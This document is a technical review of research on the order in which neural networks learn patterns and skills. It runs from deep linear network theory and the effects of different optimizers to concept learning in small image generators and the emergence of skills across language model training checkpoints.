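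A simplified version without momentum can be solved for aligned modes. Both $a$ and $b$ grow at a constant speed until the mode is complete, so if they start near zero, $u = t^2$ in suitable units of time. Every mode follows this same curve until it reaches its own strength $s$ at time $\sqrt{s}$. A mode of strength 1 therefore finishes at time 1 and a mode of strength 3 at time 1.73, which reverses the usual order. With $L$ weight matrices the finishing time is $s^{1/L}$, so extra layers bring the times closer together but do not restore the usual order.

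In the canary example, the network has learned all of the bird–fish mode at time 1 but less than 60% of the animal–plant mode. It therefore exaggerates the difference between birds and fish before it has fully learned what animals have in common. It predicts 0.74 for the canary flying but only 0.48 for the canary moving. It predicts −0.26 for the salmon flying, whereas under gradient descent this prediction would be temporarily positive.

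Experiments with the full optimizer show a similar change in nonlinear networks. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović and colleagues trained an image network on handwritten digits, each marked with a pixel whose position also gave the answer. The network began using the pixel earlier under Muon, while under stochastic gradient descent (SGD) it relied on the digit's shape for much longer. On digits without the pixel, SGD did better when the training pixel had been faint and the shape was the stronger feature, but Muon did better when the pixel had been bright and SGD had favored it.

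In a second experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained small transformers to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The transformer trained with SGD handled a step of −2, which was not in the training data, nearly as well as a step of 2, but the one trained with Muon did poorly on it. They argue that learning one thing at a time acts as a curriculum, which helps the network find structure that the tasks share. This is plausible for these small tasks, but they did not test it on large models.

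Faster learning of weak patterns can be useful. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) reports an experiment in which 99% of the images of each digit had the same color. Muon improved early on both the usual and the unusual combinations of digit and color, while two optimizers that equalize updates in other ways took much longer to improve on the unusual ones. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes similar results for text data, where Muon learned rare classes better than Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, and matched it on common classes.

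These calculations assume that each step uses the whole data set. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, showed that noise from small batches can restore the original order. Muon reduces each mode's gradient to little more than its sign. If the noise is much larger than the gradient, the sign is nearly random, but it is correct slightly more often when the gradient is larger. The average step is therefore again proportional to the gradient. In simulations of ordinary gradient descent, by contrast, noise slowed the modes without reordering them.

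The restored order is weaker, however. After a rescaling of time, the average motion in a two-layer network is

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \sqrt{u}\,(s-u).$$

If both modes start at 0.001, a mode of strength 1 takes 1.7 times as long to half-learn as a mode of strength 3, compared with 2.6 times under gradient flow. The gap widens with depth. Jacobs and Burkholz saw sharper separation in simulations with real small batches than in this equation, and suggest that their simplified noise may explain the difference.

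Their evidence from larger models is indirect, because it concerns the complexity of the weights rather than the order in which the models learned anything. They measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that the weight matrices use. When they trained a language model with 162 million parameters, a batch four times as large raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%. In an image transformer, the effective rank of one part of the attention weights rose by about 42% over the range of batch sizes.

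### Sharpness-aware minimization and Adam

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) can put weak features first for a different reason. It is designed to find solutions where the loss stays low even if the weights change a little. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance $r$ in the direction that increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights.

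Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, analyzed SAM in two-layer diagonal linear networks, where each input has its own chain of weights. For a single training example with features of sizes $\mu_1, \mu_2, \ldots$, the learned coefficient of feature $j$ grows, after a rescaling of time, at the relative rate

$$2\mu_j\left(1 - \frac{r\mu_j}{n}\right),$$

where $n$ increases with the size of the weights. Under plain gradient descent $r$ is zero, so larger features always grow faster. Now take features of size 1 and 2 with $r = 1$. When $n = 2.5$, their rates are 1.2 and 0.8, so the smaller feature grows faster. The rates are equal at $n = 3$, and by $n = 10$ they are 1.8 and 3.2.

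The scale of the initial weights determines whether this reversal happens. When the weights start large, the largest feature leads throughout. At an intermediate scale, Moon and colleagues saw five features take the lead in turn, from the smallest to the largest. When the weights start very small, all the coefficients shrink to zero and the network learns nothing, although gradient descent learns features in the clearest order from such a start.

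The theory uses a classification loss rather than squared error, and its features are the sizes of inputs in one example rather than modes of a data set. Moon and colleagues also trained image networks on handwritten digits and found that SAM put more weight on faint background pixels than gradient descent did. This result fits the theory but does not test the order it predicts.

Adam divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient, so weights with small gradients move almost as fast as those with large ones. Muon also evens out step sizes, but across directions in a weight matrix rather than across individual weights. A mode is usually spread over many weights, so the two methods can have quite different effects on the order in which the network learns modes.

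*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared Adam with gradient descent on artificial clusters of points that no straight line could separate perfectly. A two-layer ReLU network trained with gradient descent learned a straight boundary, while one trained with Adam learned a curved boundary closer to the best possible. Adam also did better on data sets with misleading correlations, although SGD could outperform both Adam and Muon in the marked-digits experiment. These results suggest that Adam weakens the preference for simple patterns, but they do not give a formula for when it learns each mode.

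The learning order is best understood for plain gradient descent, which developers of large language models do not use. Adam has long been the default, and Dragutinović and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, and NanoChat, a small open project, among the models trained with Muon instead. They describe wider use of Muon in industry as speculation. They also note that nobody yet knows how to train at large scale with stochastic gradient descent, because the runs become unstable.

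### What a definite prediction requires

To predict when a two-layer linear network trained by gradient descent will learn each mode, a forecaster needs the correlations among the inputs, the input-output correlation matrix, and the current weights. The weights give the starting amount of each mode and the imbalance between layers. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the modes do not interact, the formulas give the learning time for each mode. Otherwise, the forecaster has to solve the full equations numerically, which amounts to simulating the training run. For Muon, the forecaster also needs the batch size, and for SAM, the length of the uphill step.

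Knowing only the range of the starting values is sometimes enough to tell which of two modes will be learned first. Suppose the layers are balanced and the starting values lie between 0.0001 and 0.01. In the worst case, the stronger mode starts at the bottom of this range and the weaker one at the top. A mode of strength 2 would then be half-learned at 2.48τ, after a mode of strength 1 at 2.30τ. The stronger mode is certain to be learned before a mode of strength 1 only if its own strength is at least about 2.2.

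Wendin and Altafini show that when several modes have nearly equal strength, the layers of a deep linear network need to line up only with the group as a whole, not with each mode. One could then predict when the network will learn the group, but not which mode it will learn first.

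## Concept learning in nonlinear networks

Nonlinear networks can learn tasks in which a deep linear network has no modes to learn. The standard small example is exclusive-or (XOR), where the two inputs are each +1 or −1, and the correct output is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. Researchers have mostly studied how far strongest-first learning holds in nonlinear networks by using small models and artificial data, where they know every pattern there is to learn.

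### Pathways that compete

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) adds gates to deep linear networks to make gated deep linear networks. Each example comes with gate settings that turn some units or connections on and the others off. The network is linear for any one example, but different examples can use different pathways from input to output, so the network as a whole can compute a nonlinear function.

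The gates change the training equations only by giving each pathway its own correlation matrices, calculated from the examples that switch it on. Suppose each of the four XOR examples has its own pathway. Over all four examples, the average product of answer and input is (0, 0). For the pathway that is active only when the input is (1, −1), the average is (1, −1)/4, which has a strength of about 0.35. This pathway therefore has a mode to learn, and learns it along an S-shaped curve. Saxe and colleagues trained ordinary ReLU networks on XOR ten times from small weights, and their loss stayed close to the calculated loss.

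When pathways overlap, the speed of learning depends on more than strength. A weight matrix on many pathways learns faster because it receives a gradient from each of them. In the main example, the network has seven input channels and seven output channels. An item arrives on one input channel, and the network has to give its properties on one output channel. Each input channel is trained with only four of the output channels, so 28 of the 49 possible routes are trained. Each input or output matrix lies on four trained routes, while the middle matrix lies on all 28.

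A network could solve this task with a separate pathway for every route, or it could send all the routes through one shared representation. Both solutions give zero training error, but only the shared one works on the 21 untrained routes. Gradient descent favors the shared solution because it is learned faster. With ten channels on each side, all routes trained and equal, and very small starting weights, the equations in the paper give the shared solution a first plateau about 24 times shorter than that of separate pathways. Saxe and colleagues call this a neural race, in which no error remains to train the other solutions once one produces the right answers.

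In simulations with ten channels, networks reliably learned the shared solution only when at least about 40% of the routes were trained. Larger tests used handwritten digits and small photographs, with a different transformation for each channel, and networks again performed well on untrained routes when at least about 40% of the routes were trained. With large starting weights, the networks fitted the trained routes just as well but failed on the untrained ones, because they were in the lazy regime and never formed a shared representation.

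These results take the gates as given. In an ordinary network, training has to produce them.

### Gates in ReLU networks

A ReLU unit has a built-in gate that is open whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues used this in *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) to look for gated linear networks that match a ReLU network throughout training. One always exists, because the gates can copy the on-off state of every unit, but such a copy explains nothing. The method helps only when a few gating patterns are enough to match the ReLU network.

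Their first example adds a third input to XOR, equal to Δ when the answer is +1 and −Δ when it is −1. A straight boundary now separates the answers for any positive Δ. A gated network could use one pathway for the positive examples and one for the negative ones. The first two inputs then cancel within each pathway, leaving a mode of strength Δ/2. It could also give each example its own pathway, with a strength of $\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}/4$. The two strengths are equal at

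$$\Delta = \sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82.$$

The ReLU networks followed whichever scheme was faster, and switched close to this value. At Δ = 0.5 the strengths are 0.25 and 0.375, so the network learns a nonlinear boundary even though a straight one would work. The networks still learn the strongest structure first, but the strengths belong to gated subsets of the data, and this order doesn't always favor the solution a person would call simpler.

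In Jarvis and colleagues' main task, the network receives an item and one of three contexts, and has to produce the item's properties. Some properties hold in every context and others in only one. The matching gated network has four pathways. A common pathway is active in every context and learns first, which gives the network roughly the average answers. The other three then learn what remains, each active in two of the three contexts. With four or five contexts, Jarvis and colleagues again found a common pathway, plus, for each context, a pathway active in every context except that one.

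No hidden unit in these networks specialized in a single context. For example, no unit handled only context 1, although the network answered correctly there. Jarvis and colleagues proved that this gating is the fastest available to a ReLU network with one hidden layer on the three-context task, using simulations to rule out the last alternative.

A second hidden layer made the match looser. The timing of the drops varied over 100 runs because the layers lined up with the modes of the data at different moments. In the gated network, the common pathway lined up after about 500 passes through the data, and the context pathways only after about 12,000. The gates were also harder to identify, and for a large network there may be no short list of them.

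### Concept signal in image generators

For most networks nobody can solve the equations, but some other quantity may still play the role of a mode's strength. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) proposed one for image generators in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. They trained small diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step, on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles. They tested whether the models could draw a small blue circle, a combination the models had never seen.

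The concept signal measures how much the picture changes when one concept changes and the others stay fixed. If $G(z)$ is the picture produced by a list of concept values $z$, the signal of concept $i$ is

$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|.$$

The experimenters controlled the signal directly. For example, with colors written as (red, green, blue), a weak signal contrasts (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) with (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), and a strong one contrasts (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) with (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). The strong contrast changes each pixel in the circle four times as much. For size, they changed the difference between large and small circles. The signal should matter because these models train on squared error, and a concept that changes the picture more accounts for more of that error.

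Park and colleagues measured learning speed by the number of training steps a model needed to reach 80% accuracy on small blue circles. Stronger signals led to faster learning of both color and size, and the model learned the concept with the stronger signal first. When prompted for a small blue circle, it initially produced something close to a small red circle if size had the stronger signal, or a large blue one if color did. If training stopped at this stage, the model would reproduce the nearest combination in its training data.

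A test on photographs of celebrities is weaker evidence. The training set had no smiling women, and when prompted for one, the model at first generated women who were not smiling. This fits the theory if gender has a stronger signal than smiling, but nobody can calculate the signal for photographs, so the researchers relied on intuition to assume that it does.

Captions also affected the order, because the model learns concepts partly from words. In another experiment, Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from some captions of red triangles. As they removed it from more captions, the model took longer to draw a blue triangle on request, and the triangles it drew went from blue to purple to red. The pictures had not changed, so a forecast based only on them would have missed the delay.

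### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

The same models could draw small blue circles before ordinary prompts reliably produced them. Park and colleagues trained five models that differed only in their random starting points. With ordinary prompts, some reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, and others never did within the training run. In one alternative method, the researchers strengthened the "blue" part and weakened the "large" part of the vector that carries the prompt into the network. In another, they asked for a more extreme blue than any in the training prompts. Both methods produced these images in all five models from about 6,000 steps.

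These methods may supply part of the answer. The experimenters also tried several intervention strengths and several shades of blue, and reported the accuracy for the best shade, which makes the test more generous than an ordinary prompt. But the same search failed before about 6,000 steps, so the change at that point must have come from the model. At the same point, the pictures the model produced turned sharply away from the familiar combination.

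In another experiment, Park and colleagues took the part of the network that processes prompts from the end of a successful run and inserted it into earlier versions of the same model. The combined model could draw small blue circles when asked, starting with versions from about the time the special methods began to work. The rest of the network already had the ability by then, and later training mainly connected the prompt to it.

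A model trained on the celebrity photographs without women in hats did not produce images of them from ordinary prompts, even after two million training steps. Interventions on the internal vector began to produce them after about half a million steps.

If we define an ability's emergence time as the first training step at which the model passes a test, that time depends on how we test the model. In these experiments, ordinary prompts detected abilities about 2,000 steps too late or not at all. The evidence comes from small image generators and two or three simple concepts, and Park and colleagues present the general claim as a hypothesis.

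### Progress that reverses

Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-By Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, reduced the image experiments to a problem they could analyze. Each concept is an axis in space. The training points for concept $k$ form a cluster at distance $\mu_k$ along its axis, and the data have a spread of $\sigma_k$ in that direction. The distance represents the concept signal, and the spread represents the variety of examples. The network has to output its input unchanged. The test point lies at distance $\mu_k$ along every axis $k$, so it combines the concepts, just as the small blue circle combines two familiar ones.

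With $n$ concepts, learning along an axis depends on the average squared size of the inputs there,

$$a_k = \sigma_k^2 + \frac{\mu_k^2}{n}.$$

If two concepts have signals 2 and 1 and almost no spread, then $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 0.5$, and a network with one weight matrix learns the stronger concept four times as fast. Unlike the one-matrix networks described earlier, this network learns the concepts in a particular order, because its inputs do not have equal variance. More spread can compensate for a weak signal. If the spread along the weaker concept's axis is more than about 1.22, the network learns that concept first.

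With one matrix, the output moves steadily toward the test point. In a network with two layers that share their weights, it can turn back. Let $w_{ij}$ be the amount of input along axis $j$ that appears in the output along axis $i$. In the correct solution, $w_{11}$ and $w_{22}$ are 1 and the cross terms $w_{12}$ and $w_{21}$ are 0. From a small start, $w_{ij}$ grows at the rate $a_i + a_j$:

| Part of the map | Initial growth rate |
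|---|---|
| Stronger concept to itself, $w_{11}$ | 4 |
| Cross terms, $w_{12}$ and $w_{21}$ | 2.5 |
| Weaker concept to itself, $w_{22}$ | 1 |

The cross terms therefore grow before the network has learned the weaker concept. If they start positive, the output at the test point rises along both axes. The network appears to be learning the new combination only because it predicts the weaker concept from the stronger one. Once $w_{11}$ has finished growing, the cross terms start to shrink, at a rate of $(a_1 - a_2)/2 = 0.75$. The output moves back toward the cluster for the stronger concept, and the test error rises. Later $w_{22}$ grows, and the output reaches the right combination.

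The prediction that salmon can fly also rose and then fell, but only because of the timing of independent modes. Here the modes interact, which cannot happen in the exact solution because it requires an aligned start.

Yang, Park and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in a diffusion model trained on colored circles. The error on small blue circles fell, rose and fell again, as predicted. But in simulations with 64 dimensions instead of two, progress slowed in the middle without reversing. In some cases the cross terms suppress the weaker concept so strongly that the network never learns the combination. Early improvement on an unseen combination is therefore poor evidence that the network will soon learn it.

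### How a concept becomes one direction

So far, this report has counted a concept as learned when the network's outputs were right. A linear probe is a simple classifier that instead tests for the concept along one direction in the hidden activity, such as the direction from circles to squares. The probe is useful only if that direction stays the same when other properties of the input change.

Some evidence from real text suggests that concepts appear in order at this level too. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (2025) solves the training of a close approximation to word2vec, a method that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words around it. The model learns one set of directions at a time, and after training on Wikipedia, each of the top sets corresponded to a recognizable topic.

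Yang, Saxe and Latham worked out how consistent such a direction is at each moment of training. Their setting has two concepts, shape and color. Let $u_{\text{red}}$ be the difference in average hidden activity between red squares and red circles, and let $u_{\text{blue}}$ be the same difference between blue squares and blue circles. They measure consistency by α, the cosine of the angle between $u_{\text{red}}$ and $u_{\text{blue}}$. It is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

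Each difference has a part due to shape alone and a part due to the particular combination of shape and color. The combination part has opposite signs in $u_{\text{red}}$ and $u_{\text{blue}}$. If the two parts are at right angles, and ν is the squared length of the combination part divided by that of the shape part, then

$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}.$$

The inputs and the targets each have such a ratio, $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the final ratio is $\nu = \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}$. Suppose the raw inputs have no consistent shape direction, so $\nu_x = 1$, and the targets are nearly free of combinations, with $\nu_y = 0.04$. The final ratio is then 0.2 and the final α is 0.67.

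α overshoots 0.67 before settling there. When the starting weights are small, each part grows at a rate proportional to its strength in the inputs times its strength in the targets. In the example, the combination part grows at only 4% of the rate of the shape part, so the hidden layer again learns the strongest part first. For a while it contains almost nothing but shape, and α is close to 1. α then falls as the combination part catches up. The smaller the starting weights, the longer α stays near 1, and with very small weights training may end before α falls.

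For probes, the theory gives an approximate error rate. Suppose someone trains a shape probe on red objects and uses it on blue ones, and let $d$ be the distance between the averages for blue squares and blue circles. If the probe's readings vary around those averages with standard deviation $\sigma$, its error is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d = 6\sigma$, the error is 0.1% when α is 1, 2.3% when α is 0.67 and 50% when α is 0. A probe can therefore fail on new cases even though the network separates the shapes perfectly well there. It can also transfer better in the middle of training than at the end.

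Depth helps when the targets are cleaner than the inputs. In the same example, using six hidden layers instead of one raises the final α in the last hidden layer from 0.67 to 0.88. Yang, Saxe and Latham checked these trends by training image networks on pictures of colored shapes. As predicted, α reached a lower peak with larger starting weights, and ended higher in deeper networks and in later layers.

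The exact solution assumes that the output weights are always the best ones for the current hidden layer. The researchers also analyzed very wide two-layer networks with nonlinear units. In these networks, units with an S-shaped response behave much like linear ones. With ReLU units, the final α depends less on the targets and more on the inputs, so even perfectly clean targets do not guarantee a consistent direction. The researchers also proved that, for both types of unit, α is generally smaller after the nonlinear step than before it.

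This suggested that probes could be improved by removing the nonlinear function from the block just before the point of measurement. In a test on Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model, the concept was the difference between a word and its translation, for 18 pairs of languages. All 18 directions became more consistent, and probes transferred as well or better for 17 of them. The average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point. The test used a model that was already trained, so it does not show how the directions formed.

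### Skills that depend on other skills

In the exact linear solution, learning one mode does not change the strength of another, but some skills become learnable only after a network has learned something else.

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits. The transformers learned the thousands digit of the answer first and the units digit last, even when they had to write the answer backwards, starting with the units. People add in the opposite order, starting with the units and carrying leftwards.

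The explanation is that an input digit may give no information about a digit of the sum until the carry is known. Suppose one of two digits to be added is a 3 and the other is unknown. The last digit of the sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the 3 is no help. But if the sum is known to carry, the other digit must be 7, 8 or 9, and the last digit of the sum must be 0, 1 or 2. In the four-number task, the thousands digit is the carry from the hundreds column. Once the network learns it, the hundreds digits of the input become informative, and so on down to the units.

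Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. The transformers then failed to learn the lower digits, although the correct lower digits were still in the data. The random digits might have made training too noisy, so in another run they kept the right answers and excluded the thousands digit from the loss. The error rate on the lower digits stayed near 90%, the rate expected from guessing. Ranking the digits by their separate correlations would correctly put the thousands digit first but would not order the other three.

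Solvable models can include such dependence if the modeller specifies it. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) describes a task whose reward depends on a weighted combination of separately learned skills, and its equations match simulations with eight skills. It is harder to know which skills a network will use.

*Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe, 2025) gives an example where the obvious guess is wrong. A small transformer had to predict how potions change magic stones. Each puzzle has eight stones, arranged like the corners of a cube, and each potion moves a stone along one edge. Leaving out one pair of opposite potions from the examples in the prompt split the cube into two halves. The model had to work out the effect of a missing potion, which always leads to the other half.

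The network learned in stages. It first restricted its answers to the eight stones in the puzzle, out of 108 possible ones. It then learned to pick the right stone within the correct half of the cube while its choice between the halves was still no better than chance, although one would expect it to learn the correct half first. Its choice of half then got worse for a time.

The cause was a shortcut based on the stones' reward numbers, which follow fixed rules that show which stones are neighbours. Two of a stone's three neighbours are in its own half, which is the wrong one, so a model that guesses among the neighbours chooses the correct half only a third of the time. When the researchers hid the reward of the stone in question from the trained models, the order of the last two stages reversed.

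The number of steps in a task did not by itself predict the delay either. When the prompt showed the effect of every single potion, the model learned to predict the result of five potions in a row about as quickly as the result of two. In the opposite task, the prompt showed only the results of longer sequences, and the model had to infer the effect of one potion. Longer sequences did delay learning in this task. The model quickly learned to choose among the eight stones, but its accuracy then stayed at chance (12.5%) for longer as the sequences grew from two potions to five. Saha and colleagues suggest that the cube itself may explain why composing more steps did not slow learning, since studies with other structures have found that it does.

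## The order in which language models acquire skills

The experiments on addition, potions and colored circles used small models and tasks that the researchers designed. Language models train on ordinary text, and nobody has a list of the patterns in it. Researchers can still study the order of learning because some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during training. Many of these studies use Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI.

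### Single words, then pairs, then longer phrases

One of the first things a language model learns is how common each word is. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested Pythia checkpoints on artificial text. In one kind of text, they drew each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its frequency in the training data. In another, each token depended only on the one before it. The models' loss reached its lowest point on the first kind of text before it did on the second, both within the first few hundred training steps. The random seed made very little difference.

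Belrose and colleagues also suggest a reason for the order. They write the expected loss as a Taylor series whose first terms depend on averages of the inputs, the next on averages of products of two inputs, and so on. They prove that for text these averages are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and longer combinations. The later terms have large factorials in their denominators, so they should matter little at the start of training. This argument motivates the order but does not prove that training follows it.

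In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 checkpoints and found that the same progression continues up to sequences of five words. The models' predictions first came to resemble the frequencies of single words, then those of longer and longer sequences. The order was the same in transformers and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV, but the effect of model size on timing varied. Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, while the reverse was true of the GPT-2 models.

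The linear theory explains part of this. For a deep linear network that predicts the next word from the current one, the input-output correlation matrix is the table of word-pair frequencies. If neighboring words were independent, this table would have a single mode, given by the word frequencies. Real text adds further modes that capture how pairs depart from independence. But a deep linear network that sees the last two words can only add a contribution from each, so it cannot learn that a word follows one particular combination. The theory therefore doesn't explain why language models learn pairs before triples.

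Frequency is a simpler explanation for the whole sequence. A phrase can never occur more often than the words in it, so the training data contains fewer examples of each longer phrase.

### Ninety-one tasks in ten models

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, asked whether skills also appear in a regular order. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, forming a plural, translating a word, naming a country's capital and working out who "she" refers to. Another 38 composite tasks mostly chain simple ones together, for example turning "run" into "running" and then into "RUNNING". They tested about 20 checkpoints per model, all within the first trillion tokens of training. They defined a task's emergence time as the first checkpoint at which the model passed a fixed accuracy, which was 80% in the main comparison.

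The models first learned copying and easy cases of "she" and "he", then changing letter case, then word forms, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. They learned harder reasoning and many composite tasks last or not at all.

Liu and colleagues compared each pair of models using the rank correlation of their emergence times, which is 1 if the tasks emerge in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 over 45 pairs, with a mean of 0.81. The models came from four families and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. (They give the number of models as nine in the text, but 45 pairs correspond to the ten in their table of results, which includes a Pythia model of 2.8 billion parameters missing from their list of models.)

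The correlations between individual pairs of models suggest that similar size matters at least as much as similar data. If the statistics of the training data fixed the order, models from the same family should agree best, because their data are the most alike. But the OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters has a correlation of 0.92 with Pythia's 1.4-billion model and only 0.72 with the 13-billion OLMo-2 model. Pythia's 410-million and 2.8-billion models also reach only 0.72, while Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion models trained on very different mixtures of prose and code, reach 0.87. In the linear theory, by contrast, the order depends on the data as long as the network is wide enough to hold every mode.

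### How much of the agreement is about order

The correlations may overstate how consistent the order is across models. Liu and colleagues ranked all the tasks a model never learned as tied for last. Failing at the same tasks therefore raises the correlation between two models, even if they learned the other tasks in different orders.

This effect can be large. If two models learn the same 50 out of 100 tasks in unrelated orders and fail at the other 50, their expected rank correlation is 0.86. If they fail at only the same 20, it is still 0.48. The effect could also explain why models of similar size agree so well, since they probably fail at similar tasks. Calculating the correlation only over tasks that both models learned would remove the problem.

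Agreement was much weaker when Liu and colleagues defined emergence relative to each model's own best score. Their appendix compares the definitions for nine models, which form 36 pairs.

| A task has emerged when accuracy reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80%, for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
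| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

For OLMo-2 13B and Pythia 1.4B, the correlation falls from 0.72 with a fixed threshold of 50% to 0.09 with a relative threshold of half the best score. Liu and colleagues argue that relative thresholds are misleading, because a weak model whose best score is 10% counts as having learned the task at 5%. This objection is fair, but a relative threshold also gives nearly every task an emergence time, which breaks up the large tie among tasks that never reach the fixed threshold. Part of the fall may therefore come from removing agreement that didn't reflect the order of learning.

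Three of the six logic tasks also have only 12 questions each, and at least one of those three has only true-or-false questions. A model that guesses on 12 true-or-false questions passes the 80% threshold about once in 50 attempts, and models attempt each task around 20 times during training. Requiring three passes in a row guards against lucky passes, and the mean correlation stayed high under that rule.

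### Components and composites

Liu and colleagues expected each composite task to emerge no earlier than its components. This held in 54 of 76 comparisons. In 19, the composite emerged before one of its components, and in the remaining three it emerged before both.

All three cases involved finding a first letter. The simple version of this task gives the model a whole phrase, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composite tasks start from a single word, which may be easier. A model can also sometimes get the answer without doing both steps. For example, the Spanish for "hello" is "hola", so copying the first letter of the English word gives the first letter of the translation.

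The 54 comparisons that fit are weaker evidence than they seem, because ties count as fitting, and so does a composite that the model never learns. The 80% threshold also favors the expected order. If a model gets each of two steps right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes the chain only 64% of the time. To pass 80% on the chain, it needs about 89% on each step. Composites would therefore tend to emerge later even if the model learned nothing in sequence. The experiments on addition gave stronger evidence of dependence, because when the researchers removed the first skill, the later ones did not appear.

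Liu and colleagues also used the model's internal activity to predict the learning curves of composite tasks. For each task, they averaged this activity over prompts that the model answered correctly. They then predicted a composite task's accuracy at each checkpoint from the accuracies of other tasks at that checkpoint, giving more weight to tasks with similar activity. Over 26 composite tasks, the average R² was between about 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model.

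This R² is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it ignores errors in height. If accuracy was predicted to rise from 0 to 40% but actually rose from 0 to 80% along a curve of the same shape, the R² would be 1. The average error in accuracy was 7 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers used only simple tasks to make the predictions, the error grew to between 19 and 32 points, although the R² for OLMo-2 13B went up slightly.

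The method does not forecast new skills, because it needs both the other tasks' scores from the same moment in training and prompts on which the model already succeeds at the task in question.

### Features inside the model

Like the image generators, language models can have the information for a skill before their answers show it. A language model's last step uses a weight matrix called the readout to turn hidden activity into a score for every token. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines how this matrix develops. One of its tests was whether a model chooses "is" or "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". By training step 512 of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, a linear probe could classify the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly from the hidden activity, but the model's own choice of verb was no better than chance.

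One study described the readout at 32 checkpoints with a single dictionary of directions, or features, each shared by a group of tokens. In three Pythia models, the features changed most between about step 500 and step 1,600, roughly 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. Word categories such as animals also became detectable in the readout around then.

He and colleagues tested whether the readout itself controls the timing by training 31-million-parameter models with different readout learning rates. When they raised the rate sixteenfold, a typical feature reached its greatest strength at step 32 instead of step 128, and the gap between the probe and the model's answers closed sooner. The final losses were nearly the same. An emergence time from early in training therefore depends partly on an optimizer setting unrelated to the data, though they ran each setting only once. The tasks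 of Liu and colleagues should be less affected, because their checkpoints are roughly 20 billion tokens apart and this early period in Pythia ends after about 3 billion.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) looked for features in the middle layers of language models with a crosscoder, which fits one set of features to several checkpoints at once. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, accuracy at matching verbs to subjects rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. The model seemed to learn sentences with irregular plurals before sentences with a distracting clause.

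They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the right choice of verb at each checkpoint. Some features that mattered at 1 billion tokens responded to a single word ending, such as "-ans". One that mattered at 4 billion responded to plural nouns for people in general, and one that mattered at the end of training responded to prepositions. A feature for the word "man" mattered at 1 billion tokens, hardly at all at 4 billion, and again at the end. This pattern differs from the single S-shaped rise of a mode.

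Bayazit and colleagues conclude that models build more general concepts out of specific ones. This is not directly comparable to progressive differentiation, which seems to run in the opposite direction. A mode can spread over every item in the data, whereas a crosscoder's training penalizes features for being active and so favors narrow ones. A common word ending may also account for more of the text than an abstract category does.

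### Computing the order beforehand

If ten language models acquire skills in the same order, it is reasonable to guess that an eleventh model of the same kind will too. But we can't use that observation to predict where an untested skill would fall in the order, or how the order would change if the training data changed. Those predictions would require computing the order from the data before training, as the linear theory does.

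Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, come closest to applying the theory of deep linear networks itself to language models. They build a table with a row for every word and a column for every context, mark whether the word ever follows that context, and subtract each column's average. If the model trains on squared error and its internal vector for each context can take any value, training follows the same equations as a two-layer linear network. Starting from small weights, the model learns the modes of the table from strongest to weakest. They also trained a two-layer transformer on sentences about organisms. It separated animals from plants within 20 passes through the data, and finer categories, such as living in water, emerged between 40 and 200 passes.

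The theory is still far from predicting when a large model will learn a skill. Language models train on cross-entropy, a different measure of error, and nobody has solved the equations for it. The theory also assumes that the internal vectors have at least as many entries as there are words in the vocabulary. Zhao and Thrampoulidis found it impractical to build and decompose the table for GPT-2's training text. In the smaller text samples where they could build it, individual modes usually had no recognizable meaning, and finding groups such as past-tense verbs required combining five to seven modes. Even a correct order of modes would not show when a model learns particular skills.

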